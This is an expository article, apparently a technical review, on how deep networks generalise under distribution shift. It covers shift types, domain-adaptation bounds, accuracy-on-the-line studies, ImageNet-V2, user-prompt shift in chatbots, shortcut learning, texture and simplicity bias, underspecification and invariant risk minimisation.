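# How well deep learning generalises and transfers beyond its training data

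## What does it mean to work beyond the training distribution?

In deep learning, engineers fit a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to a collection of examples and then use it on other inputs. These inputs often differ from the examples, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen, or someone asks a language model about last week's news. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples come. Data from the same distribution are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from a different one are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later works on.

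### What a test score certifies

A network is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds in a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. It then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. After enough rounds the network gets most of its training examples right, but this proves little because a large enough network can memorise them.

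So practitioners set some examples aside before training and score the network on those. If it gets 95% of 10,000 held-out images right, ordinary sampling theory puts its true accuracy within about 0.4 percentage points of that figure. But the figure describes one source of data. As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, put it, a small test error certifies performance on new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training set. They trained many networks to spot tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and then tried them on images from a hospital absent from training, where staining and imaging practice differed. Networks with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is coin-flipping, to 95% at the new hospital. (On many other datasets the same study found that ID and OOD accuracy rise together quite regularly, but nothing in the held-out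 test guarantees it.)

*Pretraining* is a long first round of training on a broad body of data. Language models are pretrained mostly on text, to predict what comes next. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a specific purpose. *In-context learning* is learning a task from instructions or examples in the model's input, with no change to the weights. Most recent models are *transformers*, networks that process each token (a word or piece of a word) by combining information from other tokens in the input, weighted by relevance. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.

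### What can change

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its label (the correct answer) stays the same. For example, a new scanner may make every image darker without changing which images show a tumour. This shift wouldn't harm a network that had learned the true relation for every input, but real networks learn it only approximately, and most accurately where they had the most training examples.

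In *label shift*, the labels change in frequency, but each label's typical inputs stay the same. Suppose 90% of people with a disease cough and 10% of healthy people do. If one person in ten has the disease, someone with a cough has a 50% chance of having it. If one in a hundred has it, the chance is about 8%. A model fitted in the first population will flag far too many people as sick in the second, even though the disease looks the same in both.

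*Concept shift* changes the relation between input and output, so the same input now has a different right answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain, which used to be correct, over Inter Miami.

Real shifts rarely occur one at a time. A new hospital may bring a new scanner, sicker patients and doctors who draw the line between benign and malignant differently. According to Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

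Another distinction applies across all of these and probably matters more. It is whether the new inputs fall within the *support* of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that distribution can produce at all. Suppose a classifier is trained on a collection with 1% night photographs, and gets 97% of daytime photographs right and 75% of night ones. Its ID accuracy is 96.8%. If half the photographs in a new job are taken at night, accuracy falls to 86%. Both kinds of photograph were in the training data, so anyone who had scored day and night separately could have predicted the fall. If the collection had held no night photographs, nobody could have used it to measure night accuracy and predict the fall this way.

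Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call these two cases density generalisation, where the support stays the same but the frequencies change, and support generalisation, where inputs fall outside the training support. To study them, they enumerated millions of small arithmetic programs and trained transformers to recover a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. For the support test, they mapped the programs by structure and withheld the outer fifth. Performance dropped by over 30% when the models had to write programs of the withheld kind.

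### How far accuracy can fall

There is a simple bound on the damage. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a fixed model f, "f answers correctly" is an event like any other, and its probability is the model's accuracy. So for a training distribution D and a new distribution D′,

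|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

With 95% ID accuracy and a distance of 0.3, OOD accuracy can lie anywhere from 65% to 100%. The bound also holds under concept shift, because D covers inputs together with their labels. But it is very loose: in the day-and-night example, where the distance is 0.49, the bound allows OOD accuracy as low as about 48%, while the actual figure is 86%. The distance is also hard to obtain in practice, because no one can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

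Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set out to do better. Their running example is a spam filter that learns from many users' mail (the source, S) and then serves a new user (the target, T). For any rule h from the class H of rules that training could pick, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ,

plus a correction for sampling error when the divergence comes from finite samples. The term ε_S(h) is the *source error*, the share of mistakes on the old users' mail. The middle term is a *divergence* made to fit the class of rules. Take two rules from H, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The largest gap that any pair produces is the value of the term. No labels go into it, and a related quantity is available by training a classifier to tell source inputs from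 target inputs: the worse such a classifier does, the closer the domains. Finally, λ is the *combined error of the best joint rule*, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. With a source error of 5%, a divergence term of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 19%.

The bound is useful only when λ is small. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, no single filter works for both, and λ is large however similar the mail looks. Measuring λ requires labels from the target domain, which someone relying on the bound doesn't have. Zhao warns that a popular family of methods, which train a network to represent inputs so that their domain can't be identified, can shrink the divergence while raising λ if the domains require different rules. Very flexible networks pose a further difficulty, because a class that contains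 nearly every rule also contains pairs of rules that disagree on almost any chosen set of inputs, which pushes the divergence back up towards total variation.

### Why data cannot settle the answer outside the support

Both bounds become loose when new inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution, and they cannot be tightened without further assumptions. Zhao gives the short argument for this as a proposition. Let A be a region where training inputs never fall and where deployment inputs fall with probability q. Suppose every label is yes or no, and consider two worlds that have the same labels outside A and opposite labels inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learning algorithm has no basis for producing a different network in each. Any answer the network gives on an input in A is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its errors in A, as a share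 of all deployment inputs, therefore add up to q across the two worlds, so in at least one world it gets at least q/2 of deployment inputs wrong. For q = 0.2, that is at least 10%, however much training data there was.

In practice, a region can count as outside the training distribution even if its probability is not exactly zero. If a region has probability p under the training distribution, a sample of N examples misses it entirely with probability of about e^(−pN). If it would take ten times the available data to produce one example from the region on average, the sample will contain none about 90% of the time. For the learner, such a region is effectively outside the support, although more data would eventually help.

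Networks do get things right in regions where they have no data, so something other than the data must supply the answer. This is usually called *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. Suppose the examples follow y = x for x between 0 and 1. A fitted straight line predicts 10 at x = 10, while a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, predicts about 1. Both rules fit the examples exactly. Which prediction is right depends on how y actually behaves at x = 10, which the examples don't show.

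Deep networks have unintended biases of this sort. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs move further OOD, network predictions tend to drift towards a constant, often close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that would be a probability of about 10% for each. This goes against the common view that networks become wildly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The constant is a sensible default when the network can't interpret the input, but it doesn't help if the task requires the right class.

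### Getting some data from the new domain

Instead of relying on a lucky bias, one can collect examples from the new distribution. *OOD generalisation*, in the strict sense, means good performance under a shift with no data from the new distribution. *Transfer* uses what was learned on one task or domain to do better on another, normally with some new data, and *adaptation* adjusts an existing model to the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how to combine data from the original (source) domain and the new (target) domain. They minimise α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error, and the best α depends on how far apart the domains are and how many examples there are of each. When the task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of α worked better than training on source data only, on target data only, or on both with equal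 weight per example.

With language models, it is easy to mistake adaptation to a target task for generalisation without target data. Yang and colleagues count in-context learning as adaptation, alongside fine-tuning, and Zhao likens the examples in a prompt to a tiny target dataset. A model that succeeds at an unfamiliar task after seeing five worked examples may be impressive, but this is a different achievement from succeeding without any.

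### The quarrel over "interpolation"

Critics of deep learning have long said that networks only interpolate, that is, fill in between known examples, and fail when they have to extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took the words at face value. On their definition a new point is a case of interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and of extrapolation otherwise. ("Interpolation regime" has yet another meaning in the field, a model with zero training loss, which they keep apart.)

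In high dimensions, the convex hull of the training data rarely contains a new point. For points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a 1988 theorem implies that a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, for large d, unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is some 11 trillion examples at d = 100, and a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Natural images may vary in only a few underlying ways, but this does not help, because what matters is the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data. In simulations, even a one-dimensional curve needed exponentially many samples if it bent through enough dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that, if extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, generalising in high dimensions requires it even when the test data come from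 the training distribution.

Interpolation can be rare among a network's internal representations as well as among pixels. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network represents each image with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images; with 30, 1% did. Adding the remaining numbers cannot raise that share.

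Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked at the last hidden layer of typical networks and found the reverse, with most test samples inside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also looked at a last hidden layer, with 64 dimensions, but found test samples considerably outside the hull. The findings may be compatible, since the outcome depends on how many dimensions a network's activity fills. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, which seems the more useful result. He concludes that typical networks do interpolate, in the sense that test samples fall near training examples.

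The convex hull of the training data is the wrong test for what the critics meant by extrapolation. A new photograph from the same camera on the same day is in-distribution but almost certainly outside the hull. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat and a lorry from the training set is inside it, though no camera would produce that image. Balestriero and colleagues are right that extrapolation in their sense doesn't predict failure, but for the same reason their result doesn't show that networks cope with data unlike their training data.

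### When nobody knows the training distribution

ID and OOD are cleaner terms, but using them requires being able to describe the training distribution. This is easy for tumour images from named hospitals. The largest language models, however, learn from enormous mixtures of text that their developers often keep secret. Voigt and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how far OOD a test item is without access to those data, so they built their own world of arithmetic programs.

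The practical problem is *contamination*, which means that the training data include test items or other material from the test domain. A contaminated test may measure recall rather than skill. Voigt and colleagues point to severe cases in HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of programming problems. Material that is merely similar to the test has a subtler effect. Zhao observes that a model can look robust to a shift when there was hardly any shift, because the benchmark resembles something in its pretraining data. One remedy is to test models only on problems published after their training data end. This rules out most verbatim copies, but a new programming problem may still closely resemble an old one, and its publication date doesn't show how closely.

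## How much accuracy is lost when the data shift?

Image classifiers can lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy on a second test set made to the same recipe as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had, and kept to pictures uploaded in about the same years. They then showed paid workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select every picture of a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who select a picture is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues chose ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes so that, by their measurements, the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images. The result was ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 photographs. Every model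 they tried did worse on it:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Years of competition on the same test images might have produced models that suit those particular images. The newest models would then have lost the most, because their designers had the longest record of test scores to learn from. In fact they lost slightly less than AlexNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. (A penalty that hit every model equally wouldn't show up in this comparison, as Recht and colleagues admit.)

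The loss depended heavily on which pictures were chosen. When Recht and colleagues used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%, the average loss shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most-selected pictures of each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All three versions contain correctly labelled pictures from the same pool.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-V2 to the matching step, which selected new pictures that were harder to recognise than the old ones. Selection frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers judged each picture. Flickr's raw candidates include many unclear pictures, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was often a mediocre picture that scored well by chance. This was less likely for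 an ImageNet picture with the same frequency, because it had already passed a quality filter. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point accuracy loss unexplained.

That explanation may not apply to every rebuilt test set. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and found that models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy. People did about equally well on the old and new images, so the new ones seem to be harder only for the models.

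### From single losses to a line

Other test sets introduce a shift on purpose. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test photographs with added noise, fog, snow and similar damage. ObjectNet's photographs show objects without their usual backgrounds and viewing angles. WILDS is a collection of shifts from real applications. In its satellite task, networks train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The score is a network's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In the wildlife task, the test photographs come from automatic cameras in places not included in the training data. The tumour images from several hospitals are also part of WILDS, under the name Camelyon17.

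The accuracy lost on any of these sets depends on the model as well as the shift, so one model's loss is a poor guide to another's. Miller and colleagues therefore compared over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to transformers. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

They stretched both axes with the *probit* transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It sends 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so the climb from 84% to 97.7% counts for as much as the climb from 50% to 84%. The ImageNet-V2 figures show why this helps. In plain percentages, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

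new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

It works well for the better models but predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, whose measured accuracy is 24.1%. A line drawn through only AlexNet and PNASNet on the probit axes predicts about 25%.

The models fell close to straight lines on these axes. R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images and 0.990 for 790 CIFAR-10 models on images with artificial fog. The fit was looser on the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. Taori and colleagues had earlier found a line on ObjectNet too. The theoretical bounds on OOD accuracy don't predict this pattern, because they only restrict a model's accuracy to a wide range.

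Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of how a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A model's probit accuracy therefore rises in a straight line with its skill on any test set, so plotting models' probit accuracies on one test set against those on another also gives a straight line. Suppose σ is 1 on both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A model with 84% accuracy falls to 74%, while a model with 50% falls to 36%. The better model loses fewer points even though the images became harder by the same amount for both. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation, and real images may well not have a single difficulty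 on which all classifiers agree.

### What moves a model along the line

Most of what engineers adjust changes a model's ID and OOD accuracy together, so the model stays on the line. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Miller and colleagues, this was true of model size, optimisation settings, length of training and the amount of training data, which they varied from 1% to 80% of the full set. A network trained on a small sample does worse on both test sets, but its OOD accuracy is about what its ID accuracy predicts. Even methods meant to make networks robust, such as training them on inputs altered to cause mistakes, had not given higher OOD accuracy than ordinary training at the same ID accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and the satellite images.

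Pretraining on other data sometimes changes the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for a CIFAR-10 remake and the satellite images, but followed a different one for the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's varied camera angles help a network handle photographs from new wildlife cameras, but are less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

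They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the old test set over its remake, and the gap between their scores on the two sets was smaller, though it did not vanish. Part of the usual loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting the CIFAR-10 training set, and part from the remade images being harder for current methods.

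The line gives a baseline for judging claims of robustness. Write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that it predicts at ID accuracy x. The *effective robustness* of a model f, a term from Taori and colleagues, is its OOD accuracy minus that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_D′(f) − β(acc_D(f)), with β(x) = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(x) + b).

Here a and b are the slope and offset of the line through models with ordinary training on the ID data. For good ImageNet models, the simpler percentage formula gives nearly the same predictions. Suppose model A scores 75% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNet-V2. The formula predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 ≈ 63%, so A has an effective robustness of about 5 points. Model B scores 80% and 68.6%, exactly as predicted, so its effective robustness is zero. B is still marginally better on the new images. What A's designers have found is a way to gain OOD accuracy that doesn't depend on raising ID accuracy,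 and it might help B too. (CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, landed slightly above the line on a CIFAR-10 remake.)

Miller and colleagues point out that effective robustness is easy to inflate. If B answered at random half the time, with 1,000 classes, its accuracy would drop to about 40% on ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-V2. The probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts about 29% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 40% on ImageNet, so B would gain 5 points of effective robustness while becoming less accurate on both datasets. A paper that reports effective robustness should therefore also give both accuracies.

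### Where the line breaks

For the tumour images, the accuracies don't fall on a precise line. Accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs don't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't bring the accuracies closer to a line. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread but didn't remove it.

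One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital are similar, which makes a large test set behave like a small one. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few images, and OOD scores became more erratic. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect. Whatever the cause, someone who picks the network with the best ID score in such a case learns little about how well it will do at a new hospital.

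How closely accuracy on the original and altered images follows a straight line also depends on how the images are altered. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² was 0.93. This agrees with a theorem they prove for linear classifiers and two classes of normally distributed inputs. In that setting, the relationship is nearly linear if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers and the spread of the data keeps its shape. Deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows.

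Networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fully memorised the noise. The experiment involved more than 400 networks. In a smaller experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation also changed from positive to negative as the noise increased.

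To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features that have nothing to do with the true class, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each may have only a small influence. A shift that moves many of them at once can still outweigh the real signal. For a linear classifier, they prove that under certain conditions the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

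Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

In this formula, k is the number of nuisance features in use, and τ and M are the lower and upper bounds on the size of their weights. The shift moves each of these features by at least γ on average in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, with random variation σ. C is the classifier's highest score for any positive input before the shift. The result requires kτγ to be at least C, so that the combined effect of the shift is large enough to cancel that score. If all weights are 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least about 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

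More training data do not always improve OOD accuracy. In the linear experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, enlarging a training set with noisy labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because at a fixed noise rate a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise. However, a noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the effect required both noisy labels and a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used.

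### Language models and their users

A similar regularity holds for language models, at least small ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They compared losses instead of accuracies, with the loss on general text on one axis and the loss on the correct answers to test questions on the other. The points followed curves of the form

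L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where each E is the lowest loss that models trained on a given body of data can reach on that axis, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Model size hardly affected the curve, and neither did replacing the transformer with a very different architecture.

The pretraining data greatly affected how much worse the models did when the data shifted. Two transformers, each with 417 million weights, had the same average loss on general text (3.58), but the one pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had an average test loss of 4.04, while the one pretrained on C4, a more general web collection, had 4.78.

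These curves are weaker evidence about OOD performance than the lines for images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched ID and OOD test sets, so they used all combinations of text collections and tests. A good fit also doesn't imply competence, since models followed the curve on one set of science questions without ever beating chance. The main models the researchers trained had only about 420 million weights, though they also used some larger ones.

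The prompts people send to deployed chatbots also shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied this shift with WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between the public and OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening English prompts and their replies, and grouped them by date, place and type of user (early or late adopters, light or heavy users). This gave 192 pairings of training data with test prompts from elsewhere in the collection.

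Researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same group as the test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which reply was better. Similarity in the table is measured by MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

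| What differed | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

Across all the pairings, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum call this a large performance drop, but the figure measures only how often the models lost and can't be converted into lost accuracy. A model whose replies were always very slightly worse than the oracle's would lose every time.

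The differences between the rows are also hard to explain by the shift alone. Prompts from different user groups were a little more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often. The design of the contests may be part of the reason. In the comparisons over time, the oracle also trained on the earlier months that its opponent trained on, so the two models have much in common, whereas in the comparisons across user groups they trained on separate data. Heavy users also tend to send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Language may account for some of the difference between places, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French despite the English filter.

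The time comparison is probably the most informative for a company that regularly retrains a small model on its users' past prompts. In that comparison, models trained on older data did modestly worse on average, and the gap tended to grow with the delay. However, no humans judged the contests, and all the prompts date from the first year or so of mass chatbot use, when people were still working out what to ask.

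## Why do networks rely on cues that fail elsewhere?

A network that does well on held-out data and badly elsewhere has often learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many cases. Some networks recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

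### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In 95% of the training images the background matches the animal, with grass behind cows and sand behind camels. The animal's outline gives the right answer in only 90% of images, because some animals face the camera or stand behind a fence. Assume the two cues fail independently.

Training strengthens any cue that lowers the loss, whether it comes from the animal or the background. A few weights can detect grass, mostly from its colour, while an outline takes several layers to assemble from edges across the picture. The network will therefore probably learn to use the background first. Once it classifies 95% of the images correctly this way, those images add little to the loss. In a set of 10,000, the background is misleading in only 500 images, and a large network can memorise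 those without learning anything about outlines.

Learning the outline as well wouldn't even raise the network's accuracy. When the two cues disagree, the background is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all images and the outline in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The best policy is to go with the background every time, which again gives 95%. (The outline would still improve the network's confidence estimates, and so lower its loss a little.)

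The held-out images come from the same source as the training images, so their backgrounds also match the animal 95% of the time. On this test, a network that uses only the background scores 95% and one that uses only the outline scores 90%, so anyone choosing by test score will choose the network that uses the background. If backgrounds are then paired with animals at random, that network's score falls to 50%, while the network that uses the outline still scores 90%.

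Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with a small network and drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The training drawings could be classified by shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A convolutional network would not have used the position shortcut, because it is designed to apply the same small filters all over an image.

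### Texture instead of shape

Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then picked one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, did so 22.1% of the time and AlexNet 42.9%. Many answers matched neither cue, because some of the images were hard for both people and networks.

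The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which destroys the original texture but mostly preserves the shape. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time, so the architecture can use shape, but ordinary ImageNet doesn't require it. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 10% of repainted ones.

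The network trained on repainted images was more robust to almost every kind of image damage except blur, but it scored only 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained the usual way. Training on both repainted and ordinary images, then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones, raised the score to 76.7%. Texture can be a valid cue, as skin is for elephants, but it fails where it is missing or misleading.

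### Easy cues beat better ones

Networks may use texture because it is easy to detect or because it predicts the class well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, separated the two explanations with artificial data. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. Their simple cue needed one piece and predicted the class correctly 95% of the time. Each of their 49 complex cues needed six pieces, because the classes alternated in seven bands, but predicted the class correctly 100% of the time.

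Six small networks trained on these data scored 94% to 95% on held-out examples. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple cue among the examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks had ignored all 49 perfect cues. The same kinds of network could learn those cues, and reached 100% when the data didn't contain the simple one. The shortcut is worse here than in the cow example because it lowered accuracy even on the training distribution.

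A second dataset stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% from the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. Combining several networks didn't remove the bias, since each had learned the same easy cue. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer between input and output, training puts far more weight on a simple cue than on an equally predictive complex one.

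Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend to natural photographs, where the cues aren't already ranked by difficulty. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They give a rigorous definition and result, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

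### When chance picks the rule

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so simplicity alone doesn't determine how a network fails. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different networks with equally good held-out scores.

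D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days they stay infectious. An epidemic with β = 0.5 and D = 5 grows at 0.3 a day, as does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so early case counts aren't enough to distinguish them. But in the standard model the researchers use, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second.

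For deep networks, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. The damaged images in the table come from ImageNet-C at its highest intensity.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
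| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on damaged images. But the average drop in accuracy is far larger than the spread between networks. All 50 networks did badly on ObjectNet and their scores hardly differed, so chance explains very little of the drop there. The networks did get different images wrong, and two of them gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

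D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation when they tested ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from training. They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models agreed about equally well with human judgements (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

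These cases differ from the cow example, where the outline-only network loses five points of in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar conflict between held-out accuracy and transfer, in a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case a network needs them to get the best held-out score. In the underspecified cases, a network that transfers better may be just as accurate on held-out data, so finding it requires a different test.

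### Training methods meant to remove shortcuts

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the method and tested it on coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test data. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to rely on colour, so they do badly on the test data.

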